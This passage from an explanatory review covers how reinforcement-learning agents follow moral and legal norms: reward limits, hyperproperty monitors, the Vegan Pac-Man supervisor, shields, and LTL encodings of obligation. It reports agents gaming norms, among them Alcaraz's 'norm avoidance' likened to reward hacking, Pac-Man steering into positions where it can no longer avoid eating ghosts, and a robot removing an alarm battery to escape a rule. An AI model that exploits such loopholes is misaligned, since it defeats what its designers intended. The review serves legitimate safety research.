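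They first examine tasks with several objectives, and prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of them. They compare this to the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose each patient's welfare is a separate reward and the agent should do as well as possible for whoever ends up worse off. No single reward ranks policies this way, unless the same patient is worse off under every policy. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward also cannot reproduce a lexicographic order, which ranks policies by one objective and uses the next only to break ties. The robot trained on moral reward does not contradict these results, because its weight only had to put the right policy first, not reproduce the full ranking.

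The second class involves risk. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5. A cautious designer might want the agent to maximise a function of the total return that grows more slowly as the return rises. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce this function for every conceivable trajectory if the discount factor is at least 0.5. A Markov reward can still do so in particular environments, such as those where trajectories branch and never meet again.

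They call the third class modal, a term from philosophy for facts about what is possible or necessary rather than what actually happens. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. A moral example is "always leave the patient able to stop the treatment". Two wards might look identical to the agent, but in one a button stops the infusion and in the other the button is disconnected. If the patient never presses it, the trajectories are the same. A Markov reward assigns the same number to starting the infusion in both wards, even though doing so breaks the rule only in the second.

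For any one known environment, an ordinary reward can replace a modal one. But no ordinary reward can replace a modal reward in every environment, unless the modal reward doesn't actually depend on what is possible. The designer of the medical agent would have to list all the states in which the patient can still stop the infusion, separately for each ward. Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unknown environments. LTL formulas have the same limitation, since they only describe what happens along a trajectory. A label such as "the patient can stop the treatment" would remove the limitation, but someone has to determine from a model of the ward when the label is true.

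### When memory is enough

If the agent treats both patients in the same episode, the designer can solve the problem by adding a variable to the state that records what patient 1 received, as with the household robot's knock. A Markov reward of 1 for giving patient 2 the same treatment then ranks both acceptable trajectories above the two that treat the patients differently. For rules written in temporal logic, automata provide a systematic way to add such memory.

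Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to fairness over time in *Remembering to Be Fair*. In their example, two countries each receive 40,000 doses of vaccine over four months. One plan sends 10,000 a month to each. The other sends all the doses to the first country for two months and then all of them to the second. This is unfair to the second country, which has to wait, but a check of the final totals would miss it. They therefore let the designer choose when to assess fairness, and show that storing enough of the history in the state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP.

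A record of everyone's past benefits makes the state larger and can grow without limit. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older benefits less weight, which keeps the memory bounded however long the agent runs. This discounting is also a moral choice, because a patient whom the agent neglected long ago gradually loses any claim to compensation.

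### When the rule compares trajectories

In the original example, each episode contains only one patient, so memory does not help. Even a reward that depends on the whole trajectory cannot demand equal treatment, because the algebra above still holds if R is the score of an entire episode.

A monitor that checks one trajectory at a time fails for a similar reason. It has to accept "patient 1 gets A" and "patient 2 gets A" because the acceptable policy AA produces both. It also has to accept "patient 1 gets B" and "patient 2 gets B" because BB, which is also acceptable, produces them. These four are the only possible trajectories, so the monitor also accepts every trajectory of an agent that discriminates.

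Equal treatment is a hyperproperty. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the concept for security policies that no condition on individual trajectories can express. While an ordinary property is a set of trajectories, a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it can depend on which trajectories occur together. For example, equal treatment allows the set {patient 1 gets A, patient 2 gets A} but not {patient 1 gets A, patient 2 gets B}.

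HyperLTL extends LTL with names for trajectories. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, uses it to write a security rule under which two runs of a program with the same public input must look the same to an observer. Equal treatment can follow the same pattern:

∀τ ∀τ′: (severe_τ ↔ severe_τ′) → G(A_τ ↔ A_τ′)

Here ∀ means "for all" and ↔ means "if and only if". The rule requires that, for any two trajectories the agent can produce, if the patients are equally severe cases at the start, the agent gives A in both or in neither. Clarkson and Schneider extend the idea of safety to hyperproperties, and this rule still resembles a safety property because a violation can be shown with two finite trajectories and no later behaviour removes it.

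The obstacle to using a reward also has a counterpart in decision theory. Abel and Ho report a later theorem by Bowling and colleagues that uses five axioms to characterise the preferences Markov rewards can express. One axiom, independence, requires that a preference between two gambles not depend on a part they share. AA and AB share the treatment of patient 1, so under independence, preferring AA to AB implies that A is better than B for patient 2. Preferring BB to BA implies the opposite. The designer holds both preferences without thinking either treatment is better for patient 2, so they need not be incoherent, as someone who accepts the axiom might conclude they are. The designer cares whether patient 2 receives the treatment patient 1 would have received, and an episode with only one patient doesn't contain that fact.

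Constraints do better than rewards here. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Miura that constrained MDPs can express more sets of acceptable policies than Markov rewards can. Two costs are enough for the two patients. The first is 1 if patient 1 gets A or patient 2 gets B, and the second is 1 if patient 1 gets B or patient 2 gets A. With a limit of ½ on each expected cost, AA and BB are allowed, AB exceeds the first limit and BA exceeds the second. These limits also allow an agent that tosses a coin for each patient. Both patients then have the same chance of A, but half the time they get different treatments. Such an agent violates the HyperLTL formula, so the designer has to decide whether equal treatment means equal chances or the same treatment.

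Checking such a rule requires access to more than one trajectory. With a model of the agent and its environment, a verifier can compare two copies running side by side. Finkbeiner notes that this takes little memory relative to the size of the model when the formula's only trajectory quantifiers are "for all". However, the models can be enormous.

Another approach is to join many encounters into one long trajectory. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that stores every past decision and raises an alarm when two similar cases have received different outcomes. It handled neural networks with more than 350 million parameters, taking at most a few seconds per decision. Once two decisions conflict, no later decision can undo the violation, so the rule is an ordinary safety property of the long trajectory. However, Gupta and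 colleagues prove that a sequence without alarms doesn't show that the decision-maker is fair. If patient 2 never comes to the hospital, the monitor can't check what the agent would have done.

*Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) uses a one-sided version of the rule, in which past decisions about similar people set a lower bound on how well the agent must treat a newcomer, so later patients may do better than earlier ones. For fairness between groups, counts can replace the full record. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield that overrides individual decisions to keep the difference between groups within a limit at the end of a fixed period. In its example, a company hires speakers of two languages and wants the numbers to differ by no more than 10% of the team. The shield guarantees this for every sequence of applicants, but it doesn't compare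 one applicant with another.

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) samples several trajectories together and rewards the group according to how close it comes to satisfying a HyperLTL formula. This avoids the two-patient problem because the reward can depend on both treatments. In one test, two agents had to reach their goals on a grid without colliding. On three of four maps, they needed fewer steps than agents with a shield. But on two maps they averaged 0.25 and 0.53 collisions, while the shield prevented all collisions. Hsu and colleagues did not test equal treatment, and their method learns a separate policy for each trajectory in the formula. A medical agent would need the same policy for both patients, and it would have to choose a treatment for patient 1 without seeing what happens to patient 2.

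## Checking each action against norms in Vegan Pac-Man

Equal treatment is hard to check because it concerns several trajectories at once. A ban on eating ghosts looks much easier to check, since a violation takes a single step and anyone watching the game can see it. Researchers have tested this ban in the arcade game Pac-Man since 2018, and by 2026 they were using the game with deep neural networks.

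Pac-Man moves through a maze and eats food pellets while two ghosts wander at random. The version in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) has 97 pellets in a maze of 20 by 11 squares. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point with every step. Running into a ghost ends the game and costs 500 points. But after Pac-Man eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts are "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The highest possible score is 2,170, of which 800 points come from ghosts. Vegan Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, so it can score at most 1,370.

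### A restriction learned from demonstrations

The vegan version goes back to *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018). The agent had to infer the rule from demonstrations of acceptable play, using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. It learned one policy from these rewards and another from the game's score. An orchestrator learned which policy to follow at each step. An observer can see which policy is in control, but not why that policy selects a particular move.

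*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a critical discussion of this work, lists the rewards:

| Event | Reward in the game | Reward inferred from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a pellet | +10 | +0.003 |
| Eat all the pellets | +500 | +0.55 |
| Run into a ghost that is not scared | −500 | −0.97 |
| Eat a scared ghost | +200 | −0.23 |

It also questions whether the resulting policy deserves to be called ethical, and the rewards support this doubt. The penalty for dying is about four times the penalty for eating a ghost, and the reward for winning is more than twice the size of the ghost penalty. An agent that maximised these rewards would eat a ghost to save itself or to win. The ban has become one penalty among several, presumably because the demonstrations showed players who were also trying to win.

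### How the supervisor filters moves

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues wrote the rule down instead. Their supervisor is a separate program that checks the moves of a trained agent.

The norms in Vegan Pac-Man are written in defeasible deontic logic. Its defeasible rules hold by default and can be ranked, like those of the bridge-crossing robot. The logic also has strict rules, which allow no exceptions, and defeaters, which cancel a prohibition without creating an obligation, as the smoke-alarm exception does in the household example. To derive an obligation, a theorem prover needs a rule that supports it and applies in the current situation. The prover must also show that every opposing rule either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger one.

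At each step of the game, the supervisor works as follows:

1. It turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and whether the ghosts are scared, into facts.
2. It adds rules that connect the norm to the available moves. For example, if a scared ghost is at most one square away from the square north of Pac-Man, moving north counts as eating the ghost. The ban on eating ghosts then becomes a ban on moving north.
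3. The theorem prover derives which moves the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent's policy picks the one with the highest Q-value from the rest.
5. If no move is left, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It scores each move by the number of rules that apply minus the number that the move overrides, and passes the moves with the best score to the policy. It also saves a report of the situation.

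The second step is deliberately cautious. The ghost's next position is unknown, so a move that might lead to Pac-Man eating it counts as a violation.

For the fifth step, Neufeld and colleagues took inspiration from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who dealt with conflicting commands in the Vedas. His principle was to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others, which treats all norms as equally important.

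The checks are fast in this small game. The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and the search for a lesser evil took 45.6. The design doesn't depend on a particular prover. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) encodes the norms differently and uses a different reasoning program for the same game. Neufeld and colleagues preferred deontic logic to LTL because they wanted to represent what an agent should do after violating a norm.

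### A move between two ghosts

One of the saved reports describes a position in which both ghosts are scared. One is directly east of Pac-Man, and the other is around a corner to the northwest. Pac-Man can go east, go west or stop. If we put Pac-Man at (5, 3), the ghosts are at (6, 3) and (4, 4), and the distances, counted in steps along the grid, are:

| Move | Pac-Man's next square | Distance to the eastern ghost | Distance to the other ghost |
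|---|---|---|---|
| East | (6, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| West | (4, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| Stop | (5, 3) | 1 | 2 |

All three actions bring Pac-Man within one square of a ghost, so the norm forbids them all. Each also overrides the prohibition for exactly one ghost, so their scores are equal and the supervisor passes all of them to the policy. This is a poor result because going east takes Pac-Man onto a ghost's square, whereas if it stops, both ghosts may move away. The supervisor can't distinguish these cases because it counts rules and ignores probabilities. The policy then chooses among them, and it may have learned that eating a ghost earns 200 points.

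Neufeld and colleagues then added a contrary-to-duty obligation requiring Pac-Man to stand still if it eats a ghost. They modelled it on a puzzle in deontic logic in which someone who commits murder ought to murder gently. Going east or west now breaks two norms and stopping breaks only one, so the supervisor recommends stopping.

### Scores and violations

Neufeld and colleagues tested two agents, each trained on 250 games. The "hungry" agent can tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and learns to eat the scared ones, while the "safe" agent can't and learns to avoid all ghosts. Each row covers 1,000 games. In the "vegetarian" version, only eating the blue ghost is forbidden.

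| Agent | Norm enforced | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | none | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Hungry | vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Safe | none | 90.5% | 1,208 | 67 |
| Safe | vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | 20 |
| Hungry | vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | about 790, none of them blue |

The supervisor prevented almost 98% of the hungry agent's violations without reducing the number of games the agent won. A much simpler measure, hiding the difference between scared and dangerous ghosts from the agent, prevented about 96% with the same average score (third row). The supervisor's main advantage is that its owner can change the norm without retraining the agent, as in the vegetarian version, which only required deleting a rule.

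These results don't show that the supervisor is better than learning from demonstrations. The agent trained by Noothigattu and colleagues averaged 1,268.5 points and 0.03 ghosts eaten per game over only 100 games, or about three ghosts in all. Neufeld and colleagues reported that the supervised hungry agent ate none in their first test, which also covered 100 games.

### Why it still eats ghosts

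The saved reports show that nearly all the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side. One happened when he was in a dead end with a ghost at the entrance. Neufeld and colleagues argue that every move breaks the vegan norm only in these two situations, because two ghosts can't block all the exits of a junction that has three or more.

The supervisor worked correctly in those positions, but it had already let Pac-Man enter the corridor. Unlike a look-ahead shield, it checks only whether the next step could complete a violation.

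In the vegetarian game, Pac-Man also ate the blue ghost once by accident. They moved onto a power pellet at the same time, and within one step the ghost became scared and Pac-Man ate it. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule applied.

A designer can add norms that keep the agent away from dangerous places. Neufeld and colleagues tried this by forbidding the squares with power pellets. No ghost became scared, so Pac-Man ate none, but it won only 13.9% of its games. Ghosts could corner it against the forbidden squares, where it let itself be caught rather than break the rule. The policy had also been learned without the ban, so when the supervisor blocked its top-ranked move, the next one was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man would stay there until a ghost came. When Neufeld and colleagues forbade whole regions around the power pellets, which also contained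 food, Pac-Man lost every game.

### Punishing violations during training

An agent that learns the norms during training can take them into account when it plans. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore uses the supervisor as a source of training penalties. The agent receives −1 for each move that the prover shows to be forbidden. It learns two sets of Q-values, one for the game and one for these penalties.

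Neufeld combined each move's game value and expected penalties in two ways. The first adds them, with a weight on the penalties. The second ranks moves lexicographically, so the agent keeps only the moves with the best expected penalties and then picks the one with the highest game value.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best. Doubling it doubles all the expected penalties, so their order stays the same. This solves the household owner's problem of choosing a penalty if the agent is lexicographic, but an agent that adds the two values still needs a large enough weight.

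The first test used a five-by-three grid with one ghost. Both ways of combining the values gave the same results. Each figure comes from 1,000 games played after 9,000 training games.

| Penalties in training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

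On this small grid, the agent played very badly with the supervisor alone. Training with penalties preserved its performance, but it still committed many violations. Combining the two worked best, and the agent ate only one ghost, in another accident with the power pellet.

In the full maze, the agent estimated its Q-values from a few features of the position, such as how many ghosts were nearby. Penalties alone reduced the ghosts eaten in 1,000 games to 34, compared with 43 with the supervisor alone and 21 with both. These differences are small but fit Neufeld's explanation that the agent learned to avoid some of the traps.

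The lexicographic agent failed in the full maze because Pac-Man stayed on its starting square, where it had no chance of breaking the norm. When Neufeld permitted eating the blue ghost, the agent still avoided both ghosts because its features didn't include their colours. After Neufeld added the colours, the agent ate blue ghosts freely and also ate 20 orange ones.

### Counting violations

Penalising every violation equally also means that an agent has no reason to choose the lesser evil. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, demonstrates this with a merchant who carries goods across a map where there are bandits. The norms forbid entering the bandits' territory, and if bandits attack the merchant there, it must negotiate by giving up its goods. At one point the only way forward is through their territory. Once inside, the merchant breaks one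 norm if it negotiates and two if it fights, but both choices incur the same penalty. The trained merchant fought, because fighting let it keep its goods.

Neufeld redefined violations so that the prover could count them. A violation now occurs whenever the prover can derive an obligation but not its fulfilment. Previously, the supervisor excluded only moves that it could prove to be forbidden, which caused problems when an obligation could be fulfilled in several ways. For example, if singing also counted as negotiating, the old translation made both singing and giving up the goods obligatory. Since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, each obligation ruled out the other.

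The new agent first keeps the actions with the lowest expected penalties over the whole trajectory, then keeps those of these that break the fewest norms at the current step, and finally picks the one with the highest reward. With this order, the merchant gave up its goods. On another map, it entered a dangerous area because the way around led through two others. The step-by-step supervisor would have forbidden this, leading to more violations overall.

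However, the expected penalties count the steps on which the agent breaks at least one norm, not the total number of violations. The agent would therefore choose to break five norms in one step over breaking one norm in each of two steps. The norms also still have equal weight.

Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow. Neufeld avoids this by computing in advance the number of violations for every combination of labels and actions. For the merchant, this took 484 milliseconds and cut the time for 500 training episodes from 733 milliseconds to 3. The table doubles in size with each label that appears in the norms, so the method works only for small sets of norms. The logic also can't express obligations about time, such as a duty to rescue someone within 20 steps.

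### Checking plans against the law

Another way to look ahead is to check a plan before carrying it out, as Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) do in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*. Their simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid and has to work out the cube's position from camera images. The law forbids the centre cell unless a sign is green. The sign turns green only after the robot has taken the cube to a checkpoint without passing through the centre.

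A learned model predicts where each push would leave the cube. The planner uses these predictions to build a tree of possible plans, each up to three pushes long. It discards any push that would put the cube in a forbidden cell, carries out the first push of the best remaining plan, and then plans again. The laws are written in defeasible deontic logic, so the robot can account for exceptions. Another rule requires it to leave a forbidden cell if it ends up in one.

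This robot kept the cube entirely out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of 400 episodes, 5.9 times as often as a robot that ignored the law. But it reached its goal in only 66.2% of episodes, while the other robot almost always did. The law did influence its route, since it moved the cube to the centre on 7.4% of the occasions when it could have if the centre was forbidden, compared with 53.5% if the sign permitted it.

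Most violations came from errors in perception and prediction. A robot with access to the cube's true position complied 93% of the time. The ordinary robot's errors averaged about a quarter of a cell, and the largest exceeded a whole cell. Adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7% and helped the robot reach its goal more often. Errors also triggered the duty to leave a forbidden cell. In 68 of the 129 cases where the robot concluded that it had to leave one, the cube wasn't there.

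Waldner and colleagues also rescored the same episodes under different readings of the ban on the centre cell. If only the cube's centre counts, and only when the cube is at rest, the robot complied 97.8% of the time. If no part of the cube may cross the cell at any moment, it complied 65.5% of the time. This difference of 32 percentage points comes from an ambiguity similar to the one in the household owner's rule, which could forbid entering the bedroom or being in it.

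Checking plans avoids the supervisor's main weakness only within the planning horizon. A planner that plans three pushes ahead misses a trap that closes after four. Planning is also slow, at 12.5 seconds per push, although the legal reasoning accounts for only 16.6 milliseconds per decision.

### When stakeholders disagree

Except for the agent that learned from demonstrations, all these systems follow norms that a programmer chose. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) asks how an agent could take its norms from several stakeholders, such as its user, its manufacturer and the police. In Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, advisers that represent the stakeholders act as the reinforcement learning agent's conscience, as Jiminy Cricket does for the puppet Pinocchio.

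The advisers give arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation. Suppose a norm forbids a taxi from speeding. One adviser objects that the taxi is carrying a patient, and another replies that the patient is in no hurry. The reply defeats the objection, so the norm applies again. A program represents the arguments and the attacks between them as a graph, and works out whether the norm applies. The agent then learns to carry out its task while complying with the norms that apply.

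Unlike averaging the stakeholders' preferences, this method records why a norm did or didn't apply. Someone still has to make the moral judgements of which stakeholders to include and which objections are strong enough to defeat a norm. Writing down all the exceptions, and the exceptions to those exceptions, is also a lot of work, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm that automatically extracts the arguments behind an adviser's decisions. Any prejudice in those decisions would presumably end up in the arguments too.

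### Avoiding a norm instead of obeying it

An agent can exploit exceptions to a norm. If the speed limit doesn't apply when a patient is on board, a taxi could pick up a patient in order to speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designer wanted. Alcaraz encountered the problem while developing π-NoCCHIO and considers it a serious concern for other norm-following agents too.

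One version of Vegan Pac-Man has such a loophole. Neufeld and colleagues allowed Pac-Man to eat any ghost once it had broken the norm. In 1,000 games it committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain vegan norm. They suggest that the extra reward taught the agent to get into positions where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost. The increase in violations from 43 to 55 is small enough to be chance, but the agent did have an incentive to commit the first one.

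Conditional rules in LTL have the same weakness. A household robot can satisfy "if the smoke alarm sounds, alert the household" by removing the alarm's battery, because the formula G(alarm → F alert) is true of every trajectory in which the alarm never sounds.

Forbidding all avoidance would be a mistake, though. When Pac-Man leaves the power pellets alone, the ban on eating scared ghosts never applies, but its purpose is still met because the ghosts are safe. By contrast, removing the battery defeats the purpose of the rule about the alarm.

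Alcaraz defines norm avoidance and tests several countermeasures in settings that differ in three ways: whether the agent or something else suspends the norm, whether the agent can reach its goal without breaking or suspending any norm, and whether it has a second goal that it can reach only by suspending the norm. These differences matter for judging the taxi. If its job includes driving patients to hospital, it has a good reason to pick one up, and the suspended speed limit is a side effect. If it could have reached its destination on time without speeding and had no other reason to fetch a patient, it was probably avoiding the norm. A monitor that has only the labels "speeding" and "patient on board" can't distinguish the two cases without information about why the patient is in the taxi.

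## Translating norms into temporal logic and shields for a merchant agent

A shield can avoid traps like the corridors that caught the supervised Pac-Man. It uses a model of the environment to compute in advance the states from which the agent can still comply, and keeps the agent within them. Shielding tools take LTL safety properties as input, so a designer who could translate norms into such properties could use the tools unchanged. Neufeld and colleagues examined how far this works for a merchant that gathers wood and ore in a forest with bandits.

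### Working backwards from a violation

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety property and a simplified model of what the environment can do. A forest with six places can illustrate the method. The rule is G ¬camp, "never be in the bandits' camp".

| Place | Actions and their possible results |
|---|---|
| Home | stay → home; go to the bridge → bridge; go to the slope → slope |
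| Bridge | cross → market; turn back → home |
| Slope | slide down → gully |
| Gully | walk on → market or camp; wait → gully or camp |
| Market | stay → market |
| Camp | the rule is broken |

Where an action has two possible results, the merchant cannot choose between them and has to expect the worse one. The computation starts from the camp and works backwards:

1. At first, the set of losing states contains only the camp.
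2. Add every state in which each available action could lead into the set. This adds the gully, because both walking on and waiting could end in the camp.
3. Repeat the step with the larger set. The only action on the slope leads to the gully, so the slope joins the set.
4. Repeat again. The merchant can stay at home, and from the bridge it can cross to the market. No state joins the set, so the search ends.

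The remaining states (home, bridge and market) form the winning region, from which the merchant can avoid the camp forever. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie in this region. In this forest, it blocks only the move from home to the slope. A shield that checked only the next step would let the merchant go to the slope and then into the gully, and would detect a problem only there, where every action is risky.

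In their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note that this search takes time proportional to the size of the model. If a rule depends on the past, the model's states must record the relevant history, as the household robot's state records a knock. In an example by Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the controller must leave it open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

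Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents every violation, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if nothing the agent could do afterwards would guarantee avoiding a violation in every environment that fits the model.

### When every route carries some risk

Suppose bandits catch 2% of the travellers who cross the bridge. Crossing could now lead to the camp, and the backward search treats a 2% chance of capture like a certainty, so the shield blocks the crossing. The merchant can walk onto the bridge and back but never reach the market.

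Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed comparing risks instead. For each action, a verification program calculates the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. This is the action's risk. The designer picks a number δ between 0 and 1, and the shield allows an action if

δ × (its risk) ≤ (the lowest risk of any action in that state).

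Suppose walking on through the gully leads to the camp with probability 0.1. Waiting leads there with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves the merchant in the gully, where it can still walk on. The risk of waiting is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows up to twice the lowest risk, or 0.2, so it blocks waiting. With δ = 0.2, it allows up to five times the lowest risk, or 0.5, so the merchant may wait. The shield always permits the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available.

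This rule doesn't help on the bridge, though. Turning back carries no risk, because the merchant could then stay at home for good. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the rule would forbid crossing however small the risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield with a fixed limit ε on risk. With ε = 0.05, the merchant may cross the bridge (risk 0.02) but may not go to the slope (risk 0.1). They count only violations within a set number of steps, since over unlimited time even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain.

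Neither version limits the total risk. In an example by Könighofer and colleagues, an agent passes through four states and can take a safe or a risky action in each. The risky action causes an accident 10% of the time, and the designer wants the overall probability of an accident to be at most 10%. The shield allows the risky action in every state, because the agent could still behave safely from then on. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

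A better formula would not remove this problem entirely. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and avoid interfering with every policy that respects it. In their proof, an agent reaches one of two places, A or B, and in each it can act safely or cause a disaster. Suppose the agent is equally likely to reach either place and the limit is 50%. A policy that causes a disaster only in A respects the limit, but a policy that causes one in both places does not. When the agent is about to cause a disaster in A, whether the shield should intervene therefore depends on what the agent would have done in B. The two-patient problem has the same structure, because the verdict there also depends on a trajectory that did not occur.

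Designers therefore have to give something up. Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible elsewhere and can let the total risk exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the opposite and keeps to the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. They also construct shields that stay within the limit and gradually permit more as they record what the agent tries to do, though this can take many records. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, 2025) presents another method with a strict guarantee, which adds information to the state and requires the designer to know the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

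Choosing between these shields is partly a moral decision when the rule is a moral one. A shield with a 5% limit allows rare violations of a rule meant to forbid them entirely, while a shield with no tolerance may leave the agent unable to do its job.

### Effects on learning and the need for a model

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces its choice if it is unsafe. Post-shields work with already trained agents, but they complicate learning because the agent receives a reward for an action it did not choose. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two remedies. The designer can punish the agent for its original choice, or credit that choice with the reward for the replacement. In the second case, the agent has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe action. Punishment doesn't guarantee that it will stop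 either, so in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

Shields often speed up learning because the agent wastes less time on disasters. Jansen and colleagues tested this with the ordinary version of Pac-Man, in which the rule is simply to avoid being caught. These are averages over 300 training games:

| Maze and ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
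|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield looked ten steps ahead. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, this was not far enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded before he could win.

A shield can also slow learning by keeping the agent away from informative states or by blocking the best route. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages between buildings in gusty wind. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, the shielded drone learned faster and collected more reward than an unshielded one. With ε at zero, it flew a long way around the buildings and collected less. In a grid world tested by Alshiekh and colleagues, only one agent found the best path. It submitted its top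 three actions in order of preference, the shield picked the first safe one, and the agent received no penalty for the rejected ones.

All these guarantees depend on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this the main drawback, but an unavoidable one, since nobody can tell which actions are dangerous without knowing something about their consequences. If the model of the forest omits a path from the bridge to the camp, the shield will not protect the merchant on that path. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can't ensure that a camera recognises an object correctly, so it doesn't solve the problem of the child under the blanket.

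The model can leave out details that don't affect safety. For the larger Pac-Man mazes, this reduced the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹², because the model has to include the ghosts' positions but not the remaining pellets. Even so, the computation for the largest maze took about six hours on one processor core. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, and that shielding has only recently moved from computer games to robotics and autonomous driving.

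Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write that shielding is little used in reinforcement learning despite its well-developed theory. They attribute this to poor tools and the work of building models. Their tool, Tempest, now connects to standard reinforcement learning software and automatically builds the model for a family of grid worlds. For any other environment, the designer still has to write the model in a specialised language, as well as a function that matches the agent's observations to the model's states.

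### Why no formula means "obligatory"

A designer who has a model still needs a formula for the norms. Researchers have disputed whether LTL can represent norms at all, as Neufeld (2023) recounts in the doctoral thesis *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In 2015 the logician Guido Governatori showed that the obvious translation of "p is obligatory" as G p, "p is always true", gets permissions wrong. If "obligatory" means "always", then "not obligatory" means "not always", so permission to leave the house becomes a prediction that someone will leave it. A rule such as "if you may pick up wood, you may also cut it" becomes "if you ever pick up wood, you will at some time cut it". Governatori suspected that no better translation existed. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan replied in 2018 with LTL formulas satisfied by exactly the compliant trajectories in Governatori's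 example.

Neufeld and colleagues argue that the two sides meant different things by "represent". They prove that Governatori was right about one of them. Suppose that LTL had an operator O(p, q) that meant "p is obligatory when q is true", and that the formula was true of a trajectory exactly when the trajectory complied with the norm. The proof needs only one further assumption, that some trajectory σ complies with some obligation:

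1. Since σ complies with the obligation, O(p, q) is true of σ.
2. The negation ¬O(p, q) has to mean "p is not obligatory when q is true". This is a permission.
3. No trajectory can violate a permission, so σ complies with it.
4. Therefore ¬O(p, q) is also true of σ.

A formula and its negation cannot both be true of the same trajectory, so there is no such operator. The contradiction arises because compliance works differently from truth. Someone who stays home all day complies with an order to stay in, and would also comply with permission to go out. The order and the permission can't both be in force, but the person's behaviour doesn't show which one is.

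The proof assumes that truth and compliance match for permissions as well as for obligations. Without this assumption, one could still use the household owner's formula G(asleep → ¬inside), which is true of exactly the trajectories that comply. But the formula would not have the meaning of an obligation, because its negation means that the robot is at some point in the room with a sleeper, not that it is allowed to be.

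A shield only needs a specification that correctly separates trajectories that comply with the norms from those that violate them. Neufeld and colleagues define a compliance specification as an LTL formula that is true of exactly those trajectories that violate none of the norms. Alechina and colleagues took the same approach.

### Testing every combination of labels

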